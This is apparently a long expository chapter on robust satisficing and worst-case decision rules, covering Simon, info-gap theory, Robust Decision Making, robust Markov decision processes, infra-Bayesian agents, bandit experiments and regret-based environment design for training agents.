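Robust satisficing means choosing the plan that meets the performance threshold over the widest range of futures or distributions. It is separate from the simulation methods planners use alongside it. Lempert describes Robust Decision Making as a way to frame a problem, and analysts can apply minimax regret or some other rule to the same simulations. Planners who recommend robust satisficing therefore need a reason to prefer it to other rules. Nobody can yet show from long-run results that plans chosen for robustness turn out better, so the case for robust satisficing depends mostly on argument.

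### Three meanings of satisficing

Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for a rule about when to stop searching. The shopper who bought the first apple to meet her criteria was following this rule, and Simon called such criteria an aspiration level. Suppose the water utility knew that the climate would be moderate, needed a score of 40, and happened to assess desalination first. Under Simon's rule, it would build the plant, which scores exactly 40, and never learn that the other two plans score 70 and 80. That makes sense only if the likely improvement from another plan would not justify the work of assessing it.

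In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote argued that people may satisfice even when they already know all their options. Someone selling a house, for example, may accept a good price even if she could get a higher one with no extra effort and would prefer it. On this view the utility could choose desalination while knowing that small works would score twice as much. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, reports that philosophers have widely rejected the moral theory based on this idea for more than twenty years. Ben Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that every version of the theory lets people bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

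Planners who recommend robust satisficing accept a merely adequate result within each future, but they maximise the number of futures in which they get one. They compare all their plans side by side, so they have no search to end, and they don't choose a plan just because it passes. With a threshold of 50, the utility should build the reservoir, because it is good enough in more futures than either of the other plans.

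An AI agent that adopted robust satisficing would be following this last rule. The distinction is easy to miss. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe research on satisficing as two largely unconnected literatures, and RAND publications sometimes liken robust satisficing to Simon's rule. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that Simon's reason for satisficing, the effort of searching further, cannot justify a rule for comparing plans that have already been identified. An agent that can assess a thousand plans in a second would have little need for Simon's rule, but it would still have to choose among them.

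### The case from missing information

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) makes the most direct case for robust satisficing. Its main example is a student choosing among half a dozen colleges. The usual advice is to list what matters to her, weight each item, score every college from 1 to 10 on each, then multiply and add. But she may be wrong about a college's biology department, and at seventeen she may also be wrong about how much biology will matter to her. Her happiness will also depend partly on things she can't foresee, such as whether she gets on with her roommate. She could attach a probability to each of these, but Schwartz and colleagues think she would be inventing numbers because she had been taught that rational people use them. They advise her to ask which college would still be satisfactory if her estimates were badly wrong.

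They give similar advice to someone saving for retirement. Instead of looking for the investments with the highest expected return, she could decide that she needs $1 million and ask which strategy would provide it under the widest range of conditions. This kind of question can be useful even when expected returns don't settle the choice. For example, several excellent colleges may have indistinguishable expected quality but differ greatly in how good they would be if things went wrong.

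This is a stronger claim than Simon's. He thought people should satisfice because their minds are limited, which implies that an unlimited mind should maximise. Schwartz and colleagues argue that when nobody can specify the probabilities, "no amount of information-processing capacity" will help. If they are right, the argument applies to a supercomputer as much as to a student. They accept that people will disagree about which decisions are like this. If the student could find the probabilities but doing so would take too much effort, robust satisficing is only practical advice for someone with limited resources.

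Judging which option is more robust can still depend on probabilities. Suppose Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one. Schwartz and colleagues argue that she can call Brown the more robust choice without estimating how likely each professor is to leave, because Brown can lose more professors and still satisfy her. That works as long as a departure is about as likely at one college as at the other. If Brown's three biologists were all on one-year contracts and Swarthmore's had tenure, counting departures would be a poor way to choose, and she could see that only by thinking about likelihood. The info-gap theorems have the same limitation when two plans face different uncertainties.

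In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich also objects that the paper tells people to ask what outcome is good enough but gives them no method for answering. The more the student demands, the fewer the conditions under which any college will satisfy her, so she needs a way to decide how much quality to give up for robustness. His other objection is that the paper recommends the option that succeeds under the widest set of circumstances but relies on info-gap theory, which measures the distance from an estimate to the nearest failure. These criteria can favor different options. Plan J had a higher info-gap robustness than plan K but worked at far fewer river flows, so someone persuaded by the argument about the student should choose K.

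### What "more futures" means

Mogensen and Thorstad set info-gap theory aside and examine robust satisficing as it is used in Robust Decision Making. The usual complaint about a best-guess prior is that it can favour a plan that is terrible under other plausible distributions. They point out that this complaint also counts against the standard rules for credal sets. Philosophers sometimes picture a credal set as a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions. E-admissibility allows a plan if at least one member thinks it is best, and maxmin expected utility evaluates each plan only by the beliefs of the member most pessimistic about it, so both rules can leave out the beliefs of nearly all the other members.

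But saying that most of the committee disagrees requires measuring how large each part of it is. The hydrologists put the probability of the very dry future between 5 and 25 percent. Small works have an expected value of at least 55 if that probability is 20 percent or less, and the reservoir does if it is 24 percent or less. If the utility requires 55, the reservoir passes in 95 percent of the range and small works in 75 percent. These percentages look very much like probabilities that a plan will pass.

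Savage pointed out that anyone who assigns probabilities to probability distributions can average those distributions into one. If the planners spread probabilities evenly over the hydrologists' range, the average probability of the very dry future is 15 percent. They would then have a single probability, despite saying that they had none, and could maximise expected value with it.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way to avoid this problem. A measure of size is a probability only if it applies to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. On a common philosophical view of credal sets, none of the distributions is the true one. The evidence is too thin to single one out, so the correct response is the whole set. If the reservoir passes on 95 percent of the set, that figure then describes how much of the planners' own opinion supports the reservoir, not its chance of passing.

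They are not fully convinced by this themselves. People may find it natural to measure a credal set only because they picture one hidden, correct distribution inside it. Writers on deep uncertainty encourage that picture when they call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that true probabilities exist.

Most planning studies count futures instead of distributions, and the reply fails for them because exactly one of the futures will happen. A measure of how many futures a plan passes in therefore behaves like a probability. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this about their own robustness measure in 1972. If we change each score in the water table to 1 if it reaches 50 and 0 if it doesn't, and give the four futures equal probability, the expected values are 0.5 for small works, 0.75 for the reservoir and 0 for desalination. Ranking plans by these values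 gives the same result as counting futures. A water utility that adopted robust satisficing to avoid probabilities would be acting as if it had chosen equal ones and a rather crude pass-or-fail way of valuing outcomes.

The objection does not apply to every comparison. The reservoir passes in every future where small works pass, and in the dry one as well, so planners can call its range wider without using a measure, and no choice of probabilities could make small works more likely to pass. The comparison between small works and the drought scheme does depend on how planners count futures. The drought scheme scores 80 in the very dry future, where it passes, and 20 or less elsewhere, while small works pass in two other futures. Small works win by two to one if planners count the columns of the table, but lose by three to two if they divide the very dry future into three grades. Planners could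 therefore check whether one plan's successes include all of another's. Unless they do, the claim of greater robustness depends on weights, and the planners should say which weights they are using.

### Why count "good enough" instead of "best"

Even if planners have an acceptable way to measure ranges, they could use it to count the cases in which a plan is best instead of the cases in which it is good enough. Starr's domain criterion originally did this: it measured how many of the possible probability distributions would make a plan optimal. Wanting robustness is therefore not in itself a reason to satisfice.

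Mogensen and Thorstad look for a reason in voting theory. If we treat each distribution in a credal set as a voter, counting how often a plan is best amounts to plurality voting, in which each person votes for one candidate. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

Under plurality voting, two similar options can split the majority's vote and let a less popular one win. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40 percent prefer the tax alone. The combined policy wins. If someone adds a second combined policy with a more generous subsidy and the majority divides evenly between the two, each gets 30 percent and the tax wins with 40, although most voters still prefer either combined policy to it. Under approval voting, the majority can vote for both combined policies,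 so each gets 60 percent and the tax loses.

The problem is worse for plans than for politicians, because planners can divide plans up almost however they like. A reservoir with a 30-metre wall and one with a 31-metre wall could count as one plan or two. Small works and the reservoir are each best over half of the hydrologists' range, but if the two wall heights count as separate plans and split the reservoir's half between them, small works come first. When planners instead count how often each plan reaches a fixed threshold, adding a plan cannot change the count for any other, so the new plan may win but the existing plans stay in the same order.

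This protection depends on the threshold staying fixed. Robust Decision Making studies often define a good enough result as one with small regret, and regrets can change when the list of plans does. Suppose the utility accepts a regret of up to 40. The reservoir is then satisfactory in all four futures, and small works and desalination are each satisfactory in three. If the utility adds the drought scheme to the list, the reservoir is no longer satisfactory in the very dry future, so the three original plans tie at three futures each. Lempert, Popper and Bankes favour regret because it helps officials avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that a ranking stays the same when someone adds an option that nobody will choose.

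They also argue that a regret threshold misdescribes catastrophes. If it turned out that a runaway greenhouse effect would make the Earth uninhabitable whatever anyone did, every policy would have almost no regret and so would count as satisfactory. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it doesn't distinguish between failures. If no plan can reach 50 in the very dry future, scores of 10 and −60 both count as failures, although −60 is far worse for the town. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) describes a kind of satisficing that would fix this. When a situation will stay below the threshold whatever an agent does, this kind of satisficing requires the agent to do everything possible to improve the situation. Planners could adopt the same principle by comparing the size of the shortfall in futures where every plan fails.

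The voting analogy shows that approval voting has an important advantage over plurality voting, but not that it is better than every other method. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest remaining obstacle to their defence, because some other methods don't need a threshold. One such method compares the plans in pairs. The optimistic hydrologist ranked small works first, then the reservoir, then desalination. The middle one ranked the reservoir first, then desalination, then small works, and the pessimist ranked desalination first, then the reservoir, then small works. The reservoir beats each rival by two votes to one. Approval voting also selects the reservoir if each hydrologist approves of plans with an expected value of at least 45, but at a threshold of 40 desalination wins with three votes to the reservoir's two. Pairwise voting doesn't always produce a winner, since A can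 beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. When it does, a defender of robust satisficing has to explain what the threshold adds.

### Dominated plans and arbitrary thresholds

Counting only the futures in which a plan is good enough can rank it equal to a plan that scores higher in every future. This looks like Slote's mistake, but Slote held that reaching the threshold is enough to make a choice rational, while Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that planners need only treat robust satisficing as a necessary condition. Planners would keep the plans that are good enough in the most futures, then choose among those on other grounds. They could begin by discarding any plan that does worse than another in every future.

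Using robust satisficing as a first filter solves the problem of ties, but it can still reject a plan that narrowly misses the threshold in one future. With a threshold of 50, suppose one plan scores 51 in all four futures and another scores 100 in three of them and 49 in the last. The first passes four times and the second three times, so the filter removes the second. The utility gives up 49 points in each of three futures to gain two points in the fourth. A looser filter that required only three passes would keep both plans, but the utility would then need another rule to choose between them. Comparing averages favours the second plan but requires weighting the futures. Comparing worst scores favours the first but uses only one of each plan's four scores. A looser filter therefore leaves the hardest part of the choice to the rules that robust satisficing was supposed to replace.

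The near miss matters so much because the count depends entirely on one required value, and people often have no good reason for choosing that value over one slightly higher or lower. If the utility requires an expected value of 59, the reservoir is good enough across 55 percent of the hydrologists' range and small works across 53 percent. If it requires 60, small works lead by 47 percent to 45.

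Some thresholds mark a real change in outcomes, such as the one for Lake Powell, which is just above the level at which the dam stops generating electricity. A retirement target of $1 million is more arbitrary, because a fund of $999,000 is worth almost as much. Robust satisficing is therefore much more convincing for the lake than for the fund. Even for the lake, though, an expected value maximiser can account for the sudden loss by assigning a very low value to any outcome in which generation stops. A real threshold is a good reason to treat failure as a serious loss, but a weaker reason to treat all successes as equally good.

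### Whether the heuristic defence extends to machines

A more modest defence treats robust satisficing as a procedure for making choices rather than a standard for what makes a choice right, which avoids many of these problems. Someone might believe that the right actions are those with the best expected results and still think it a mistake to calculate expected results when dealing with her family, because acting out of love usually works out better. Mogensen and Thorstad leave open whether robust satisficing is meant as a standard or a procedure. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad argues that methods for deep uncertainty are heuristics, procedures that ignore some information in order to reach good decisions with reasonable effort. He argues that institutions should often use them even if expected utility is the correct standard.

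This reading also answers Sniedovich's complaint that info-gap theory is only maximin under another name. A procedure can be new even if its rule for the final choice is familiar, because planners also need guidance on how to build a model, where to look for better plans and when to stop.

Thorstad gives three reasons why the heuristics may do better than explicit calculation, and four ways in which they particularly suit institutions, by which he means public agencies and companies. Only some of these premises hold for a machine with far more computing power.

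Computing power weakens the premise about cost the most. Thorstad argues that under deep uncertainty, a probabilistic model good enough to match these methods would be enormously expensive, and that most institutions couldn't afford one. A machine could build and run large models cheaply. Once somebody has supplied a distribution, the machine can usually estimate a plan's expected value by averaging over a few thousand randomly chosen futures, which is no harder than simulating an ensemble for Robust Decision Making. But finding a trustworthy distribution remains expensive.

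According to Thorstad, reputable consultants will often refuse to build a probabilistic model of a deeply uncertain problem because they can't make it reliable. A machine may build one anyway, but that doesn't make the model any better. The machine might find patterns in existing records that human analysts had missed, and some uncertainty that looked deep would then turn out to be shallow. But where the records don't contain the answer, as with rainfall in 2060, a machine can't build a reliable model either.

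Thorstad also appeals to cases where less information gives better predictions. A curve with sixty adjustable numbers can pass through every point in sixty years of rainfall data, but it will usually predict the next year worse than a simple average would, because it has fitted the noise as well as the pattern. A faster computer doesn't add years of data, so this premise applies well to AI agents. But it supports using simple models rather than satisficing thresholds, since an agent could use a simple model and still maximise expected value within it.

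The comparison with institutions is less favourable. Thorstad notes that institutions have the expertise for elaborate modelling, which a capable machine would share. But institutions also decide collectively, and these methods help people who disagree about forecasts to work together. A single agent has no such disagreement to resolve, unless it acts for several people with different views. Thorstad also observes, in discussing Simon's rule, that a varied group may find it hard to agree on an aspiration level. Planners who have to agree on a performance threshold face the same difficulty.

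Institutions learned these methods by working on problems of the relevant kind. Royal Dutch/Shell, for example, developed scenario planning to manage long-term investments when oil prices and politics were unpredictable. Thorstad takes such origins as some evidence that the methods suit similar problems elsewhere. They are poor evidence about software, because the methods were developed by people who needed a few clear scenarios to discuss together. The evidence is limited for institutions too. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a heuristic needs a record of success, and these methods don't yet have a long-run one. The known failures of traditional forecasting don't make up for this, because they support any other alternative equally.

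The last premise concerns stakes. Institutions reserve these methods for large decisions because the analysis takes so much time and money. A machine that could do the analysis in a minute could also apply it to small decisions, but it would often have less reason to. If an agent makes the same minor purchase a thousand times, and suppliers don't change their behaviour in response, it can learn how often each outcome occurs and use those frequencies as probabilities.

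Thorstad's defence and the one by Schwartz and colleagues therefore have different consequences for an agent that becomes more capable. If robust satisficing is a heuristic, as Thorstad argues, the agent should give it up for any problem where another procedure gives better results, which could happen through better modelling alone. Schwartz and colleagues defend it as the correct standard wherever probabilities are missing, so better modelling would make no difference until it yielded evidence for those probabilities. Under either defence, an agent planning for a reservoir that has to last until 2060 could use robust satisficing today, but under Thorstad's it would also have to keep testing the method against simpler rules and expected value.

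## Agents that plan with sets of probabilities

Unlike the water utility, which chooses once among three plans, a software agent may act thousands of times, and each action affects the choices it faces next. Computer scientists have extended worst-case reasoning to such agents by replacing the single probability distribution with a credal set and looking for the actions with the best guaranteed result. These agents maximise the guaranteed result and use no performance threshold, so they aim for robustness without satisficing.

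### Worst-case planning one step at a time

Researchers usually model repeated choice as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It then moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and collects a reward r(s, a, s′). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. The value v(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards.

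In a robust Markov decision process, the agent has a set C(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state instead of a single one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the worst-case form of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the states that may follow it:

v(s) = maxₐ min over P in C(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], summing over the next states s′.

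This applies maxmin expected utility at every step: the agent takes the action whose lowest expected result is highest.

Suppose an agent runs a pump for the utility, and the pump is either working or broken. Running it hard earns 10 points a day and running it gently earns 8. If the pump breaks, the agent earns nothing the next day while engineers repair it. Gentle use breaks the pump on 10 percent of days. The engineers' best estimate for hard use is 20 percent, but they think anything from 10 to 50 percent is possible. The discount factor is 0.9.

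The agent can start by valuing both states at zero and then apply the equation repeatedly. In the first round only today's reward counts, so hard use wins by 10 to 8. The working state is now worth 10 and the broken state 0. In the second round, the worst distribution for hard use breaks the pump half the time, which gives 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 14.5. Gentle use gives 8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 16.1 and stays ahead in every later round. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least 10 percent, and the value of the working state settles at 73.4. Here is what each way of running the pump is worth in the long run:

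| Chance that hard use breaks the pump | Run hard | Run gently |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | **91.7** | 73.4 |
| 20% (best estimate) | **84.7** | 73.4 |
| 50% | 69.0 | **73.4** |

By using the pump gently, the robust agent gains 4.4 points in the worst case but gives up about 11 if the engineers' estimate is right. An agent using minimax regret would run the pump hard, because its largest regret would then be 4.4, compared with 18.3 for gentle use. So some of the robust agent's caution comes from the maximin rule, not the set of probabilities.

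### Worst cases that cannot all be true

The equation requires the agent to find the worst distribution separately for each state and action. It can do this if the set is (s,a)-rectangular, which means the probabilities for one state and action place no limits on the probabilities for any other. The pump meets this condition because only one number is uncertain.

A reservoir's rainfall depends on the same unknown climate whether the reservoir is full or low. The main danger is flooding when it is full and drought when it is low. An agent that takes the worst case separately for each state will assume heavy rain whenever the reservoir is full and hardly any whenever it is low, though no single climate behaves like that. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that assuming this kind of independence can make plans overly conservative, and that researchers have proposed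 weaker conditions for this reason. One of them, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent but allows links between the actions available in the same state.

A two-state example from Grand-Clément shows how much such a link can matter. The agent waits in one state and wants to reach the other. Its first action succeeds with probability p and is worth 1 if it succeeds. Its second action succeeds with probability 1 − p and is worth 2 if it succeeds. Waiting earns nothing, the discount factor is 0.5, and p can be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent always uses the same action, p could be such that the action never succeeds, and the agent would wait forever. But if it chooses at random each time, using the first action about 73 percent of the time, it guarantees itself a value of 0.85, because no single p makes both actions fail. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, p could be different for each action,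 so both could fail and the guarantee would be zero.

Weaker conditions make the calculation harder. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that for (s,a)-rectangular sets with flat sides and a fixed discount factor, a standard algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Without any condition, even finding the worst-case result of one given plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the two rectangular conditions are the only ones under which the step-by-step calculation works for every problem. The designer of a reservoir agent may therefore have to choose between planning for an impossible climate and solving a much harder problem.

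### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An agent that learns may also fail to consider the true hypothesis. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how its environment behaves, and shifts probability towards the ones that predict well. The usual guarantees assume that the list includes the true one. The agent that buys parts for a manufacturer might consider only hypotheses that give suppliers a fixed chance of accepting a low offer. If the suppliers are reacting to its habits, the agent can still become confident in one of these hypotheses, even though all of them are false.

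Vanessa Kosoy, of the Technion in Israel, and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. A very capable agent's environment is the whole world, including the agent itself and possibly more complex agents. Appel argues in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that such an agent can't have a complete description of its environment among its hypotheses. It may still be able to learn some property of the environment, such as that every other digit in a sequence is 0.

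A hypothesis is then the set of all distributions that have the property. The buying agent could consider the hypothesis that suppliers never raise prices by more than 5 percent a month, which may be true whatever their reasons. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected value over the set, as if an opponent, whom Diffractor calls Murphy, picked the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a related use in planning, in which an agent can merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones, remain agnostic about the details, and still have a guarantee about its performance in the detailed world.

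An agent can use sets of distributions for some parts of its environment and single distributions for others. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed distributions describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set can describe the people around it, who may also change their behaviour in response to its actions.

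### An update that keeps to the plan

An agent that learns as it goes needs more than a set of distributions, as a coin-toss example from Diffractor shows. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". It considers two possible environments and has no probability for either. In the first, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

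Before the toss, the agent plans to say "tails" if the coin lands tails, because this helps in the first environment and does no harm in the second. If it also plans to say "tails" after heads, it earns 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. If it plans to say "heads" after heads, it earns 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The highest guaranteed average is 0.5, so the agent plans to say "tails" either way.

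Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so the agent has learned nothing about which one it is in. If it looks only at what it can still earn, "heads" is worth 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and "tails" is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The worst case is 0 for both choices, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

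Infra-Bayesianism solves this by attaching two numbers to each distribution in the set, a scale λ and an offset b. The agent values a policy at λ × (expected reward) + b. The scale is the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has seen. The offset is the expected reward contributed by the possibilities that the observation has ruled out. After heads, the scale is 0.5 in both environments. The offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first, where the agent would have earned 1 after tails, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second.

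| After heads, the agent says | First environment | Second environment | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | **0.5** |

These figures are the same as before the toss, so the agent still says "tails". In general, an observation L turns the pair (λμ, b) into (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)), where μ is the distribution, μL is the part of it that fits the observation, and λμ((1 − L)g) is the expected value of the reward g over the part that doesn't. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

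An agent with this update can reconsider at every step and still carry out its original plan. The woman in Elga's example failed to do this when she declined both bets. But the agent's choice after heads depends on what it would have earned after tails, which it knows did not happen. Anyone who thinks that only future results should matter will call this a mistake. A designer who wants a guarantee that holds from the day of deployment has good reason to accept this dependence, because an agent that might say "heads" can guarantee only 0.25.

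### What the first experiments found

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version of such an agent. They tested it mainly on bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. They measured cumulative regret, the total reward a learner loses over time compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true environment. The agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one when its set contained only one probability distribution.

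In the first test of robustness, arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, for reasons the agent doesn't know. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4 per pull. In the worst case, it gets 0.3 less per pull than the better arm would give, whereas an agent that always pulls arm 1 can get 0.5 less.

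This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents, because each one in the test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the two ranges would also choose arm 2. They correctly point out that the ranges alone do not determine which prior a Bayesian agent should use, but this matters less when the obvious prior leads to the same action.

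They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave another containing $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55 percent accurate. Because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, the experiment tested how it handles an environment that reacts to its policy, not how it handles missing probabilities.

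The trap bandit is more informative. In each run, one arm gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 70 percent arm is also a trap that occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm gave rewards more often, but not to whether the world was safe or risky. The greedy Bayesian agents, which always take the action with the highest expected reward, assigned probabilities to both.

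| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the catastrophe that the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior suffered, but it did no better than the Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. More exploration hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior. Its catastrophe rate was still 64.5 percent with Thompson sampling, a method that sometimes tries actions that don't currently look best.

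The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a trap that is triggered 1 percent of the time. The agent then loses an average of 9.6 points each time it pulls the trapped arm, because it gets 0.7 − 10 points instead of 0.3. So in the typical risky run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm only once. In the typical safe run, it lost 0.4 points on 99 of its 100 pulls, because it learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided that arm in case it was trapped.

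With these numbers, a Bayesian agent takes the risk only if it is confident that the world is safe. Suppose it knows which arm pays better and gives the risky world a probability of α. The better arm is then worth 0.7 − 10α and the other 0.3, so the agent will choose the better arm only if α is below 4 percent. If it thought safe and risky worlds equally likely, it would be as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. Like the study of the polluted lake, the experiment is evidence against a confident wrong prior, not against priors in general.

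### Refusing good news

Even if arm 1 in the first test paid out more often than arm 2 for a thousand pulls, the infra-Bayesian agent would still pull arm 2. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive, only to lower its payoff once the agent switches. But the agent would also keep pulling arm 2 if there were no adversary and arm 1 were simply better, so its cumulative regret can grow in proportion to the number of pulls.

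The pump agent has the same fault. It always runs the pump gently, so it never learns how well the pump withstands hard use. A one-day trial of hard use would lower the agent's guaranteed total by only about 0.6 points, and the agent could gain up to 18 points if the pump is sturdy. A strict maximin agent still won't run the trial, because it plans for the worst case, in which the pump is fragile and the trial only loses points.

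Whether learning can improve a guarantee depends on what the set contains. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly picks one of two actions. Either the first always leads to a reward of 1 and the second to nothing, or the reverse. The agent can try one at random and then stick to whichever action works. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees about 4.3 points. If the set also includes every intermediate case, then in the worst one each action works half the time, so the agent has nothing useful to learn and the guarantee falls to about 2.4.

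Appel and Kosoy deal with this by giving the agent many hypotheses, some of which guarantee more reward than others. They measure cumulative regret against the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. If M is a true hypothesis and f(a) is the lowest expected reward from action a under M, then regret over T rounds is T × maxₐ f(a) minus the learner's expected total reward. More than one hypothesis can be true at once, and a good learner must have low regret against every true one.

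Suppose the agent in the first test also considers the hypothesis that arm 1 always pays out at least 60 percent of the time. If that is true, a learner with low regret must eventually average nearly 0.6 or more, so it can't stay with arm 2 when arm 2 pays only 0.4. If arm 1 starts well and then deteriorates, the new hypothesis is false, but the original ranges still hold and the learner must still earn nearly 0.4. So planning with sets doesn't inherently prevent learning, but an agent has to risk some early losses to find out which hypotheses hold.

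These losses can be small in the long run. For robust linear bandits, where each hypothesis limits the possible outcomes through linear equations, Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can keep its regret over T rounds growing only about as fast as √T. With a hundred times as many rounds, the average loss per round falls to about a tenth. They prove the same rate for robust Markov decision processes faced in repeated episodes, where the best earlier result was T^(2/3). But they don't address computational efficiency, and their algorithms may take far too long to run.

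In a robust bandit problem, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found that a fast algorithm exists when arms and outcomes are points inside balls, in any number of dimensions, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy.

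The learner starts with a deliberately narrow guess about which average outcomes are possible, which makes it optimistic because the guess leaves out many bad cases. It picks the arm with the best guarantee under that guess and plays it for a while. If the average outcome falls outside the guess, the learner widens the guess and chooses again. The number of times it must do this grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T. With rounds grouped in blocks of fixed length, regret grows about as fast as T^(2/3). A version that ends a block as soon as the evidence against the guess is strong enough achieves √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

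Small changes make the problem NP-hard. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) does so, and this is the natural shape when the outcome is one item from a list. Letting the arms fill a many-sided solid has the same effect. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard. These results describe worst-case difficulty as problems grow, and an agent with a short list of arms can use an existing fast algorithm. But they make it unlikely that one efficient method will cover every kind of set a designer might want.

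### Who draws the set

An agent that has recorded many transitions between states can build its set by putting a margin of error around each observed frequency. Grand-Clément explains that if the method of building the set captures the true probabilities 95 percent of the time, the agent's plan will achieve its calculated value at least 95 percent of the time. This is a strong argument for using sets when the agent has too little data from a stable process. The guarantee doesn't help if the process has changed since the data was recorded.

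Otherwise somebody has to choose the limits, and a small change in them can reverse the decision, as it could with the hydrologists' range. If the engineers put the highest plausible chance of a breakdown at 40 percent, hard use is worth 73.5 in the worst case and the robust agent runs the pump hard. At 41 percent it runs the pump gently. A Bayesian agent also depends on a number somebody chose, but the engineers can test a best estimate of 20 percent against experience more easily than a claim about the worst that could happen.

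A set described by a property has an advantage over a list of scenarios because the designer doesn't have to imagine each cause. The ranges in the first bandit test cover every mechanism that keeps the payoffs within them, including ones nobody has thought of, though the designer still has to defend the ranges.

In the trap bandit, the set was closer to a list of safe worlds and worlds where the better arm was the trap. If the designers had added worlds where the worse arm was the trap, an agent that knew which arm gave more reward would have faced a worst case of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 for the better arm and 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 for the other. If it had to settle on one arm, it would have chosen the better one, which was the trap in the risky worlds of the original experiment.

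## Trained agents and language models as planners

An infra-Bayesian agent applies an explicit rule to a set of hypotheses its designer wrote down. Most AI agents have no such rule in their code, because they learn their behavior from training. A designer who wants a trained agent to be robust has to change what it trains on or what it aims for.

### Training where regret is highest

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to increase them. Developers usually train it in many versions of a simulated environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) showed that the usual ways of choosing those versions correspond to old rules for making decisions without probabilities. Drawing versions at random, known as domain randomisation, corresponds to weighting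 them equally. Letting an adversary build the versions in which the agent gets the least reward corresponds to maximin, and their own method, PAIRED, corresponds to minimax regret.

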